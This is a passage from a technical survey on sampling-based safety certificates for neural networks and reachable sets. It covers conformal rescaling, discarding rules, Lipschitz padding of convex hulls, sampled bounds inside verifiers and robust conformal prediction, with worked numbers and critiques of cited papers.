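As the previous section noted for half-spaces, an engineer can safely leave out k extreme outputs by fixing k in advance and drawing more samples. For a convex family with p parameters, the general rule, which Dietrich and colleagues take from Campi and Garatti, is

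C(k + p − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + p − 1.

The final set must exclude all k discarded samples. The factor in front compensates for the engineer's freedom to choose which samples to discard, for example by trying several choices and keeping the one that shrinks the set most. With k = 0, the rule reduces to the binomial bound from earlier. With p = 1, the factor is 1, so a half-space with five discards needs 442 samples. For a disc with five discards, the factor is 21, and the disc needs 591 samples, compared with 324 when it must contain every sample.

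Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, show that tolerating a few failures in the sample can enlarge the region certified as safe. They used a neural network to mark the starting positions from which three cars can avoid colliding. They then sampled positions from the marked region, simulated each one and counted the collisions. When they allowed no collisions in the sample, they could guarantee 99.999 percent safety for a region of volume 0.56. Allowing some collisions raised the volume to 0.81 and lowered the guarantee only to 99.974 percent.

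Their formula for a given region is the binomial tail from the holdout test. They looked at many candidate regions, which normally requires a correction, but they set δ to 10⁻¹⁶, so even a thousand candidates would raise the total failure probability to only 10⁻¹³.

### Rescaling a fixed shape

Sometimes a set has a good shape but the wrong size. Split conformal prediction keeps the shape and uses fresh outputs to set the size:

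1. Fit a shape on one batch of samples and fix it.
2. Draw K fresh outputs and give each a score that measures how far out it lies. For a ball, this can be the distance from the centre. For an ellipsoid, it can be the factor by which the ellipsoid must grow or shrink to reach the output.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores. Let q̂ be the score in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding up.
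4. Return the set of all outputs with a score of at most q̂.

The next output's score is equally likely to have any of the K + 1 ranks among all the scores, so it is at most q̂ with probability at least 1 − α for any network and any noise.

For a ball with centre c rescaled to radius q̂, the certified margin is b + aᵀc − q̂‖a‖*. Shrinking an oversized ball raises the margin and can recover a withheld certificate, but it can't correct a badly placed centre. In the triangle example, the smallest disc has centre (1, 0), radius 1 and a margin of −0.5. Shrinking it to cover 90 percent of outputs reduces the radius to about 0.75 and raises the margin only to about −0.25. A margin of zero would require a radius of 0.5, at which the disc covers only 57 percent of outputs.

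The same method can enlarge a set. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees*, predicted the outputs of a linear system whose equations they treated as unknown. Given a limit on the noise, they could compute an envelope that was certain to contain the outputs, but it was very loose, so they trained a transformer to predict tighter sets, which had no guarantee. For each of 200 fresh trajectories, they measured how far the predicted set had to grow to include the real output, and they used these distances as scores at α = 0.05.

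With one arrangement of sensors, the enlarged sets had an average width of 0.68 at the first predicted step, compared with 3.30 for the envelope. Two steps later, the widths were 0.73 and 6.26. In both calibration and testing, the group kept only trajectories that began inside the fitted starting sets. All the test trajectories it kept stayed inside the enlarged sets.

### Average coverage and the calibration set in hand

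The usual conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration batches the engineer might have drawn. The engineer has only one of them. For scores with a continuous distribution, the coverage that a given batch produces follows a Beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(K + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(K + 1)α⌋.

With K = 1,047 and α = 0.05, l is 52 and coverage follows a Beta(996, 52) distribution. Mean coverage is just over 95 percent, as guaranteed, but the chance that a particular batch gives coverage below 95 percent is about 46 percent. An engineer who wants confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ can claim coverage of only about 90 percent. For the 200 trajectories that Zhang and colleagues used, the chance of falling short of 95 percent could be as high as about 45 percent, although their test results suggest that the sets covered more.

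Getting the stronger guarantee only requires the engineer to drop fewer scores. If they drop the k highest, the probability that the set misses more than ε of the outputs is

Σ C(K, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(K−i), with the sum running over i = 0, …, k.

With 1,047 scores and α = 0.05, the standard procedure drops 51 of them. The engineer can drop at most 15 to guarantee 95 percent coverage with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

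This sum is also the discarding rule for p = 1. If the shape is fixed and the engineer decides in advance to drop the same number of top scores, conformal prediction and discarding return the same set with the same guarantee. In practice, people often choose the number differently, and Dietrich and colleagues measured the effect in 2026. They fitted a conservative ellipse to 1,500 outputs of the Duffing oscillator, then resized it with 1,047 fresh samples at an error rate of 5 percent.

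Conformal prediction reduced the volume by 3.2, while discarding samples reduced it by only 0.2. For scale, the ellipses in another test in the same study had an average volume of 19.5. The conformal set was smaller because it aimed for 95 percent coverage only on average, while discarding guaranteed 95 percent with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. The study also used a simplified formula that allowed only six discards, so using the exact limit of 15 would have narrowed the gap a little. With 72,347 samples, coverage varies much less from batch to batch, and the two methods produced nearly identical sets, both with a volume 2.6 below the original.

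### Why the error rate can't come from the observed count

In a holdout test, the engineer fixes the set and counts the misses, whereas in conformal prediction the engineer fixes the number of scores to drop and the samples determine the set. If the engineer counts k misses for the original set, chooses α to match k, and then resizes the set with the same samples, the Beta distribution no longer applies. It assumes that the number of scores to drop was fixed in advance, but here that number depends on the samples. Dietrich and colleagues write that Lin and Bansal made this mistake in their conformal method.

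The repair is the same as for choosing λ after looking. There are K + 1 possible counts, so each gets a failure probability of δ/(K + 1), and the guarantee then holds for whichever count occurs. Averaged over 50 trials with δ = 10⁻⁹, the repair had this effect:

| Fresh samples | ε from holdout test | ε from repaired conformal method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

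The volumes hardly differed, so the engineer weakened the guarantee for almost no gain. If the original set is acceptable, it is better to keep it and report the holdout result.

### Outputs with millions of dimensions

A segmentation network labels each pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian, by scoring it for every class. One of the networks in Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, produces 8,294,400 scores per image. An ellipsoid with an unrestricted shape would have trillions of parameters, too many for the binomial bound to be useful. Conformal prediction still works because it reduces each output to a single number.

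The plain version puts a box around all the scores. For each coordinate k, an earlier batch gives a centre c_k and a scale τ_k, which is the largest distance from the centre in that batch. Each fresh output then gets the score

R = max over k of |y_k − c_k| / τ_k.

With threshold q̂, the box extends τ_k·q̂ from its centre in each direction along coordinate k. The box can be very loose because it ignores correlations and so includes combinations of scores that never occur together. It can also be loose because a single coordinate far from its centre raises R, and a higher threshold widens every side of the box.

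Hashemi and colleagues replaced the box with a set that follows the outputs more closely:

1. Draw a batch of outputs, compress them to a few principal directions, and take their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them.
2. For each fresh output, find a nearby point in the hull by solving a linear program, and record the difference between the two.
3. Use the conformal method to put a box around these differences.
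4. Enlarge the hull by that box.

The differences are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the box around the differences is also small. An earlier approach trained a small network to imitate the large one and computed the range of its outputs, but it ran out of time or memory when the noise affected many pixels.

The first comparison of the two methods used a small network with two outputs, 200,000 calibration samples and a permitted miss rate of 0.0001. In a million new simulations, the box had a miss rate of 0.000013 and the enlarged hull had a miss rate of 0.000012, even though the hull fitted the outputs more closely. For the large networks, 8,000 calibration samples guaranteed 99.9 percent coverage with 99.7 percent confidence. That confidence applies to each image separately, so the expected number of false guarantees across 200 test images could be as high as 0.6. The average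 running time per image ranged from 5.6 minutes for chest X-rays to 18.3 minutes for street scenes.

On another street-scene dataset, the plain box performed about as well as the more elaborate set, so the group used the box to compare their approach with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. The box left less than 0.08 percent of pixels uncertified, compared with 5 to 39 percent for two smoothing methods. However, the guarantees differ, because the box covers noise drawn at random from a region around the image, while smoothing protects against every change within that region, though only for the smoothed version of the network.

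How the group certified pixels may explain why the box did so well. They reduced the final set to one interval per score, and certified a pixel if the interval for its predicted class lay entirely above all the others. This step discards the correlations that the hull captured.

When only the labels matter, an engineer doesn't need to fit a set. They can list the pixels whose labels never change across one batch of noisy images, fix that list, and then draw fresh images. A fresh image counts as a miss if any listed pixel changes its label, and the holdout formula gives a joint guarantee for the whole list.

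### Penalising misses

The penalty weight ρ in the reachable sets of Pantazis and Chong, which an earlier section contrasted with λ, is a further kind of regularisation. It builds a preference for coverage into the fit itself. Each sample gets a variable ξ_j for how far it lies outside the set, and the optimisation becomes

minimise size(θ) + ρ Σ ξ_j, subject to g(y_j, θ) ≤ ξ_j and ξ_j ≥ 0 for every j,

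where g is zero or less for outputs inside the set. As ρ goes to infinity, the requirement to contain every sample returns.

The penalty weight ρ determines how many samples a half-space leaves out. Suppose the engineer maximises t − ρ Σ max(0, t − s(y_j)), where t is the certified margin. Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the objective, but subtracts ρ times that amount for each sample already below t. The optimisation therefore raises t as long as fewer than 1/ρ samples lie below it. For any ρ between 1/6 and 1/5, it stops at the sixth-lowest sample, so the penalty has the same effect as discarding the five lowest samples.

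The number of samples left out depends on ρ but not on N. Five samples are 1.1 percent of 442 but only 0.11 percent of 4,420, so an engineer who wants to leave out a constant share must lower ρ as N grows. Pantazis and Chong (2026) note the same effect in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data*, where adding samples at a fixed ρ gives misses more weight relative to the size of the set.

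For richer sets, the number of samples left out varies from one batch of samples to the next, so the guarantee must be calculated from a count made after the fit. This count, k, includes every sample outside the set and the samples on its edge that determine it. In the half-space example with 442 samples, k is 6 and the wait-and-judge equation gives ε = 0.062 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An engineer who works out beforehand that exactly five samples will fall outside can use the discarding rule instead and claim ε = 0.05.

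In the reachable-set paper, Pantazis and Chong also derive a lower limit on the miss probability, which helps in judging tightness. If even the upper limit is far below the permitted ε, the engineer can lower ρ and shrink the set.

Their state-estimation paper also certifies the size of the sets. They estimate the hidden state of a system from noisy measurements, using boxes whose centres and widths depend on the inputs so far. A new sequence of inputs can produce a box that contains the true state but is too wide to be useful. They therefore count a trajectory as a failure if its outputs leave the boxes or if the boxes exceed a learned size limit. A single bound covers both kinds of failure, without a separate calibration set.

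The method was tested with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 training trajectories. Each test was repeated 15 times, and the results were checked on 2,500 new trajectories. With more training trajectories, failures became rarer and the bounds moved closer to the observed rates.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | What to fix before drawing the certifying samples |
|---|---|---|
| Convex family, no adjustments after sampling | Binomial bound, no separate test | Family, λ and N |
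| Non-convex family, or a set adjusted by hand | Holdout test | The finished set |
| Scarce samples and quick refitting | Wait and judge | The fitting procedure |
| A few extreme outputs make the set too large | Discarding, or a penalty with a count afterwards | The number of discards, or ρ |
| Good shape but wrong size | Conformal rescaling | The shape and the number of scores to drop |

If fresh outputs are easy to generate, the holdout test is the best default, even for a set that already has a guarantee from another method. For conformal rescaling, the engineer should use the binomial sum to choose how many scores to drop, unless the user needs only average coverage.

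## Dangerous outputs that a high-coverage set can leave out

A holdout test can confirm that a set covers 99.9 percent of outputs, but it gives little information about where the other 0.1 percent fall. The certificate is true whether they lie just outside the set or far from it, deep in the unsafe region.

### Probability and distance

Suppose a network has a single output, which is safe when it is at most 3. With probability 0.999 the output is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is 5. The interval [0, 1.2] is then a valid ε-cover for ε = 0.001, with a certified margin of 1.8, although the output 5 has a safety level of −2. If the rare output were 500, the coverage and certified margin would be the same. There is also a 56 percent chance that 581 samples would all miss the rare output.

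The Hausdorff distance measures the largest gap between two sets. For every point in each set, find the distance to the other set, and take the largest of these distances:

d_H(A, B) = max { sup of dist(a, B) over a in A, sup of dist(b, A) over b in B }.

In the example, the output 5 is 3.8 away from the interval, and the interval extends only 0.2 past the outputs between 0 and 1. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these two distances, 3.8. It would be 498.8 if the rare output were 500.

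Safety depends on how far the possible outputs lie outside the estimated set Ŷ. If every possible output lies within a distance η of Ŷ, the worst-case level r* is at least r̂(Ŷ) − η‖a‖. How far Ŷ extends beyond the possible outputs determines its tightness.

### How unsafe a rare output can be

Coverage alone does not bound η, so a bound requires knowledge about the network. This is usually a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input by a distance u changes the output by at most Lu. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) showed how little this helps in high dimensions.

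Let the input be uniformly distributed in the d-dimensional unit ball, and let h(x) be the negative of the safety level, so that a positive value means an unsafe output. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L and is positive with probability ε. It can still reach the following height:

1. Take the cone h(x) = t − L‖x‖, which has its peak t at the centre of the ball.
2. The cone is positive where ‖x‖ < t/L, which is a smaller ball of radius t/L.
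3. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the smaller ball has probability (t/L)^d.
4. Setting this equal to ε gives t = Lε^(1/d).

For ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the peak is about 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.50 in ten and 0.93 in a hundred. A cone of height 1 would be unsafe everywhere inside the ball. In a hundred dimensions, a network that is safe 99.9 percent of the time can have a worst output almost as bad as that of a network that is never safe, because a ball of radius 0.93 holds only a thousandth of the unit ball's volume.

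The cone is a worst case, and a real network may behave much better, but an engineer who knows only ε and L can't rule out the worst case. Limiting the violation to γ requires ε to be at most (γ/L)^d. Since ε falls roughly as one over the number of holdout samples, this takes at least (L/γ)^d samples. For γ = L/10, that is 100 samples in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions.

An engineer who has L can also replace random samples with test inputs spread evenly over the input region, then add a margin of L times the largest distance from any input to its nearest test point. Dietrich and colleagues call this "sample and cover". It gives a deterministic guarantee for about the same number of runs. Known results in optimisation show that no method relying only on function values and L can do better in the worst case, even if it chooses each test input after seeing the earlier results.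 If a function is flat except for one narrow peak, results from the flat part don't show where the peak is.

### Recovering the whole set from samples

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask how many samples an estimate needs to be within a Hausdorff distance η of the true set. They study a dynamical system with n state variables that starts at a random point in an initial set and runs for a time T. The estimate uses only the states where the trajectories end. The analysis makes three assumptions:

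- **Geometry.** The initial set has the same volume as a ball of radius R. It has no thin spikes, because a ball of radius r₀ fits inside it against every point of its boundary.
- **Dynamics.** The system's equations have Lipschitz constant L, so the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(LT).
- **Sampling.** The probability density is at least a fixed fraction q of the uniform density everywhere in the initial set.

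Together, these assumptions ensure that a region of radius η around any reachable state has a probability of at least q(η / (2e^(LT)R))^n. No part of the reachable set is then both far from the rest and extremely unlikely. With K = e^(LT)R/η, the number of samples that suffices is

N ≥ (1/q)(4K)^n (n ln(8K) + ln(1/δ)).

The proof covers the reachable set with small balls and shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a sample. Any estimate that contains all the samples then comes within η of every reachable state. How far the estimate extends past the reachable set depends on the estimate's shape. A convex hull, for example, fills in any hollows in the set.

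There is also a lower bound. If η is small enough compared with r₀, R is at least 4r₀ and

N < ½(K/2)^n ln(1/(2δ)),

then every possible estimator fails on at least one system in the class with probability above δ. For K = 20, q = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the two bounds are:

| State dimension | Too few samples in the worst case | Enough samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 541 | 139,000 |
| 4 | 54,100 | 1.3 billion |
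| 8 | 541 million | 8.7 × 10¹⁶ |

By comparison, a holdout test for 95 percent coverage needs 225 clean samples in any dimension. Liu and colleagues describe their bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. This is correct for the dependence on accuracy and time, but the constants differ by a factor of 2 × 8^n, which grows exponentially with the dimension n. The upper bound is therefore of little use for planning an experiment.

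To prove the lower bound, the paper constructs two initial sets that are hard to tell apart, each a large ball with a small hole in a different place. The dynamics expand everything evenly until the holes have a radius slightly above 2η, so no single estimate can be within η of both reachable sets. A sample can distinguish the two cases only if it lands where one of them has its hole, and the probability of this is about (2/K)^n. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with n for any method that uses independent samples, whichever estimator it uses.

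This construction is less of a safety concern than it may seem, because the holes are near the middle of the ball and an estimate that fills them in still contains every reachable state. That estimate fails the Hausdorff test because it is too loose. The cone is more worrying for a certificate because the samples miss an unsafe output.

The assumption about sampling density matters in practice because noise values near the edge of their range are often rare. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of density on a disc that the dynamics stretched sideways. They drew starting points from three distributions over the same disc, one uniform and two whose density fell to zero at the edge. With a million samples and a set bounded by a polynomial, the average Hausdorff error was 0.007 for the uniform distribution, 0.061 for the one whose density fell slowly and 0.180 for the one whose density fell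 quickly.

### Targeted sampling on a robot arm

The lower bound applies only to independent samples, so Liu and colleagues also tested a method that searches for extreme outputs. After each round, the method computes the centre and spread of the endpoints so far. It then uses gradient steps to adjust the starting states so that their endpoints move farther from the centre. Every simulated endpoint, including those from intermediate steps, counts towards the total.

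The test system was a simulated robot arm with two, three or four links. Each link adds an angle and a velocity, so the state has four, six or eight dimensions. The fitted error curves imply the following costs:

| State dimension | Increase in samples to halve the error, uniform | Increase in samples to halve the error, targeted | Lower error from targeting at 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times | 39% |
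| 6 | 27 times | 13 times | 36% |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times | 31% |

Targeting helps considerably, but the number of samples needed to halve the error still rises steeply with dimension. The paper concludes that targeting improves the constants but not the scaling. Its fits are slightly more favorable, since the error also fell faster with each added sample. Tests at only three different dimensions are too few to establish how the required number of samples grows in general. With only three samples, targeting made the error slightly worse on the two larger arms, probably because it concentrated on a few directions too early.

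The arm's controller kept nearby trajectories from spreading much, and the error grew slowly with the length of the simulation rather than exponentially, as the bounds allow. The factor e^(nLT) describes the most expansion that L permits, so it can greatly overestimate the expansion in a well-controlled system.

Targeted samples can't support a coverage theorem, but an engineer can still use them to enlarge a set. Adding targeted outputs to a convex hull never reduces its coverage, and a holdout test on ordinary random samples can then certify the enlarged hull's coverage.

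### Padding the convex hull

If an engineer knows the system's Lipschitz constant L and the input has few dimensions, they can get a worst-case guarantee by enlarging a fitted set by a fixed distance. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) runs the system on M sampled inputs, takes the convex hull of the outputs and pads it by η on all sides. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the padded hull contains every possible output.

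The argument is similar to the covering proof above:

1. Cover the boundary of the input set with D balls of radius η/(2L).
2. Let Λ be a lower bound on the probability that a sampled input lands in any one of these balls. All M samples miss a given ball with probability at most (1 − Λ)^M.
3. The probability that at least one ball stays empty is therefore at most δ = D(1 − Λ)^M.
4. If no ball is empty, every boundary input is within η/L of a sample, so its output is within η of a sampled output and inside the padded hull.

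This also covers the interior, provided that the boundary of the output set comes from the boundary of the input set. If the network folds its inputs so that this condition fails, the samples and the balls have to cover the whole input set.

The samples only need to reach every part of the boundary, so the engineer can draw them from any distribution that does this, even if it differs from the noise the system will meet in use. In one of the paper's tests, concentrating the samples near the boundary made the hull more accurate. The guarantee still holds if the noise shifts, as long as the inputs stay within the assumed set.

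In one example, a small neural-network controller has a two-dimensional starting state in a square with sides of 0.5. For η = 0.02 and L = 1, 101 balls cover the boundary, and a uniformly drawn boundary sample lands in any given ball with probability 0.01. The chance that M independent samples miss at least one ball is at most 101 × 0.99^M, and setting this bound to 10⁻⁴ gives M ≈ 1,376. The padding reduces the certified margin by 0.02 when a has length 1.

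That guarantee depends on L. Lew and colleagues set it to 1 because the controller stabilises the system, but a stable system can amplify a disturbance before it dies out. If L were really 2, the same guarantee would need 2,896 samples, and a certificate based on 1,376 would be unproven. For ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many regions, the paper suggests sampling the gradient and taking the largest value as L. This works only if the samples reach every region, and they can miss a tiny region with a steep slope just as they can miss a rare dangerous output. Formal methods can compute a safe upper bound on L, but a loose bound requires more padding or more samples.

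When L is small and known, the padded hull can be tighter than the result of a formal method. On the same controller, with 1,000 samples and η = 0.02, the hull was more accurate than ReachLP, which bounds the controller's outputs with certainty. ReachLP's sets became looser with each time step, while the hull's padding stayed the same. However, the stated guarantee requires more than 1,000 samples.

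Smoothness reduces the padding. Suppose every boundary input is within a distance g of a sample. The Lipschitz argument then requires padding of Lg, whereas Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, prove that

½(L/r + H)g²

is enough. Here r is the radius of a ball that can roll along the boundary of the input set on both sides, and H limits how fast the derivative of f changes. Because the padding now depends on g², halving the gap reduces it to a quarter. The improvement comes from the shape of a smooth hull at its most extreme point in any direction. The boundary there runs at right angles to that direction, so a sample slightly to one side falls only a little short.

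If the outputs fill a unit disc and f leaves the inputs unchanged, the Lipschitz argument requires about 315 evenly spaced samples for a padding of 0.01, while the new bound requires about 23. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets (2023)* derives similar bounds for dynamical systems, also by showing that the hull has a smooth boundary. The conditions exclude ReLU networks because they have kinks. They also exclude input sets with corners, unless the engineer first replaces the set with a smooth approximation.

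Smoothness doesn't remove the dependence on dimension. For m inputs and M random boundary samples, the error shrinks roughly as (ln M / M)^(2/(m−1)). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes twice as many samples for three inputs, 23 times as many for ten, and about 800 trillion times as many for a hundred.

### Whether to remove the probability layers

Dietrich and colleagues accept that engineers may reasonably object to a guarantee with two layers of probability, but they conclude that removing either layer is rarely worthwhile. In their view, sampling is attractive because it needs few runs and almost no knowledge of the system, and a worst-case guarantee gives up both advantages. An engineer who knows L often has enough information to use a conventional method without random samples. Removing one layer also takes about as many runs as removing both, so there is little reason to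 remove only one.

Liu and colleagues say geometric accuracy is arguably necessary when safety is critical, because a set that misses very little probability can still miss an entire separate region. Their lower bound supports the other group's estimate of what that accuracy requires. The two groups mainly disagree about how much the location of the missed outputs matters.

If every failure does about the same harm, as when a classifier mislabels an image, the failure rate describes the risk well, and the size of the deviation adds little. If a small deviation is harmless and a large one is fatal, the size matters most, and the failure rate leaves it out. In that case, padding the set is worth considering for systems with two or three uncertain inputs and a reliable Lipschitz constant L, where it takes a few thousand runs. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, no realistic number of samples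 would be enough.

The engineer can also bound the probability of a severe failure separately. Suppose they define a catastrophic output in advance as one with a safety level below −1, and see none in a million independent runs. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the probability of such an output is at most about 0.0000115, whatever the dimension. This is a much stronger claim about the worst outputs than a single certificate at ε = 0.001, though it doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

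### Inputs that an adversary chooses

An adversary can pick one of the missed unsafe inputs every time, and high dimension brings those inputs close to ordinary ones. In the cone example with ε = 0.001, the unsafe inputs form a ball of radius ε^(1/d) around the centre. Half of all random inputs lie within 0.5^(1/d) of the centre, so an input at this median distance is the following distance from the unsafe region:

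| Input dimension | Median distance from centre | Radius of unsafe region | Distance to unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

In a hundred dimensions, a network can handle 99.9 percent of random inputs correctly and still fail after a small deliberate change to almost any of them. The small digit-classification networks that Anderson and Sojoudi certified beyond their worst-case radius are a real example of this gap between random and worst-case robustness.

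A random-noise certificate does give some protection if its margin is large and L is known. Let L now be the Lipschitz constant of the safety level as a function of the input, and let the noise be uniform in the unit ball. The worst-case safety level is then at least

r̂ − 2Lε^(1/d).

To see why, suppose some input had a lower level than this. Then every input within a distance of slightly more than 2ε^(1/d) of it would have a level below r̂. Even if the input is at the edge of the unit ball, the part of that neighbourhood inside the unit ball contains a ball of half the neighbourhood's radius. The neighbourhood's probability would therefore exceed ε, which contradicts the certificate.

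At ε = 0.001, the deduction is 0.06L in two dimensions, L in ten and 1.87L in a hundred. The safety level can't vary by more than 2L across the ball, so in a hundred dimensions the certificate guarantees almost nothing beyond what L already implies.

With confidence 1 − δ, the padded hull contains every output the network can produce from the assumed input set, including any that an adversary would choose, even after seeing the samples. When the input has too many dimensions for padding, an engineer can run a targeted search for unsafe outputs. Finding one proves that the network is vulnerable, but finding none does not prove that it is safe. A guarantee against hostile inputs then has to come from a method that analyses the network itself, such as the exact verifiers described at the start.

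## Using sampled estimates inside a larger certificate

Methods that analyse the network itself can protect against hostile inputs, but some of the quantities they need are slow to compute. An engineer can replace these quantities with sampled estimates and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. The estimates are often faster to compute and tighter than the safe bounds they replace. But the proof relies on exact quantities, so the engineer has to account for every sampling error in the final claim.

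As with several safety constraints, the failure probabilities of the sampled statements add up, and so do the shares of inputs they leave out. A network may have thousands of neurons, so both sums can grow quickly.

### Bounds inside the network

Marzari and colleagues use sampling to speed up verifiers that work by linear relaxation, the approach behind PROVEN's affine bounds. For a ReLU network, such a verifier works as follows:

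1. For each neuron, find an interval [l, u] that contains the neuron's input z for every allowed network input.
2. If l is at least zero, the neuron passes z on unchanged. If u is at most zero, it outputs zero. Either way, it is exactly linear.
3. If the interval extends to both sides of zero, enclose the neuron's output between two lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz for some α between 0 and 1.
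4. Combine the lines from the output back to the input. The result is an affine function that lies below the safety level, and its minimum over the input region is easy to compute.

Shorter intervals bring the two lines closer together. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to find the intervals, treats the extremes of different neurons as if they could all occur at once, so the intervals get looser with each layer. Marzari and colleagues' method, PT-LiRPA, runs random inputs through the network and records the smallest and largest z at each neuron. In a toy network with four hidden neurons, the true lowest output is −33. CROWN, a standard verifier, proves a lower bound of −42, and using intervals from 10,000 samples raises the bound to −34.4.

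A sampled interval can only err by being too short, which is the unsafe kind of error. Suppose the input z to a ReLU neuron ranges from −1 to 1, but the samples only reach from −0.5 to 0.5. At z = 1, the upper line of the resulting relaxation gives 0.75, although the neuron outputs 1. If z is negative in every sample, the verifier treats the neuron's output as always zero, however large the rare positive values of z are.

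The reported gains are substantial. These are the average noise radii that each method certified on ten images, for digit classifiers and for classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-10):

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 × 1,024 units | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0558 |
| Digits, 3 × 1,024 units | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0665 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 units | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0087 |
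| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 units | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0047 |

The sampling took less than half a second per network. Marzari and colleagues also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN, a leading exact verifier, and ran the combination on competition problems. On one set of 24 image problems, the number verified as safe rose from 15 to 21, and the running time fell from 1,430 to 426 seconds. On another set of 72, the number rose from 69 to 71 and the time fell from 1,554 to 409 seconds. Sampling gave no benefit on a set of smaller networks.

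### From one neuron to the whole network

The basic guarantee comes from Samuel Wilks's 1942 work on tolerance limits. With n random inputs, the paper says, the interval between the smallest and largest z covers at least a fraction R of the region with probability 1 − Rⁿ. That formula is correct for one end of the interval. With two ends, the probability of covering too little is

Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹,

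which is the binomial bound for two parameters. At R = 0.999 and 99 percent confidence, the paper's formula requires 4,603 samples, but the interval then fails up to 5.6 percent of the time. The correct number is about 6,640.

To cover a fraction R of the region for the whole network, the paper divides both the missed share 1 − R and the failure probability among the m neurons. With two layers of 1,024 neurons, the two-sided formula then requires about 31 million samples. The paper requires a separate batch for each neuron, but one shared batch gives essentially the same guarantee. The experiments used 350,000 samples, so by this argument almost 9 percent of the region could be uncovered.

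If covering a fraction R of the region is enough, a simpler method needs much less computation. The lowest of 4,603 sampled safety levels gives a half-space certificate at ε = 0.001 with 99 percent confidence, whatever the size of the network. With 350,000 samples, ε falls to about 0.000013. Sampling inside the network is therefore worthwhile only if the result also covers the remaining inputs, which are the ones an adversary would look for.

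Marzari and colleagues try to cover values outside the sampled range with extreme value theory, the study of the largest and smallest values in a sample. They extend each end of an interval by a multiple of the gap between the two most extreme samples at that end. If each extended end fails with probability at most δ₁, all m intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mδ₁.

One of the paper's experiments sets δ₁ to 0.01 and describes the results as 99 percent reliable. With 2,048 neurons, however, 2mδ₁ is about 41, so the bound guarantees nothing about the network. At this δ₁, the corrections already averaged about 9 percent of the most extreme observed value. A 99 percent guarantee for the network needs a δ₁ of about 0.0000024, which makes the corrections roughly 4,100 times as large. According to the paper, its main comparisons meet the 99 percent requirement for the whole network,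 but corrections that large are hard to reconcile with the tight bounds it reports.

The correction formula also appears to contain an error. The paper assumes that near the true minimum, the probability of a value within t of it is proportional to tᵃ. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest samples, then for large samples the true minimum is at least

Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − δ₁)^(−1/a) − 1)

with probability 1 − δ₁. The paper prints the exponent as −a instead of −1/a. The two agree when a = 1, but at a = 10 and δ₁ = 0.01 the printed version would hold only about 37 percent of the time.

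Even the right formula requires samples close to the true extremes, which are hard to reach in high dimensions. Take a first-layer neuron that adds up 784 pixels, each varying independently and uniformly by up to 0.1. Its true range extends 78.4 to either side of the centre, but 350,000 samples typically reach only about 7.5. A verifier can compute the range exactly in the first layer, so sampling is unnecessary there. In deeper layers, where interval arithmetic is loose, the same problem can occur unnoticed.

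Repeated sampling increases the chance of an error. For the smallest digit classifier, the search for the largest certified radii computed sampled intervals 253 times, or about 25 times per image. If each computation can fail 1 percent of the time, the chance of a false radius for a given image could be as high as 25 percent. The verifier also samples again in each part when it splits the region, yet the paper states the same confidence for the entire search.

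Marzari and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the bounds are sound. For one image and one digit classifier, they computed the exact range of each of the ten outputs, and every range lay inside the corresponding PT-LiRPA range. This doesn't establish 99 percent confidence for other networks. The exact verifier could not decide the eight extra competition problems that PT-LiRPA marked as safe in time, so there were no exact answers to compare them with.

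### Prediction sets under attack

Sampling error can also invalidate a conformal prediction set, which for a classifier is a list of possible labels. The classifier gives each label a score that is higher the worse the label fits the image. The list includes every label whose score is below the usual conformal threshold, computed from calibration images for error rate α. An adversary who alters the test image can push the true label's score above the threshold.

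Randomised smoothing limits how far the adversary can push it. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and averages their scores. Even if the original score changes abruptly, the average changes slowly. If the average is q and the adversary moves the image by at most r, the new average lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, with r/σ = 0.5, an average of 0.80 can fall to 0.63 or rise to 0.91.

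Gendler, Weng and colleagues used this in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2021). They applied Φ⁻¹ to the averages, calibrated a threshold as usual, and raised it by r/σ. If the true label's score was below the old threshold for the clean image, it must be below the new one for the altered image.

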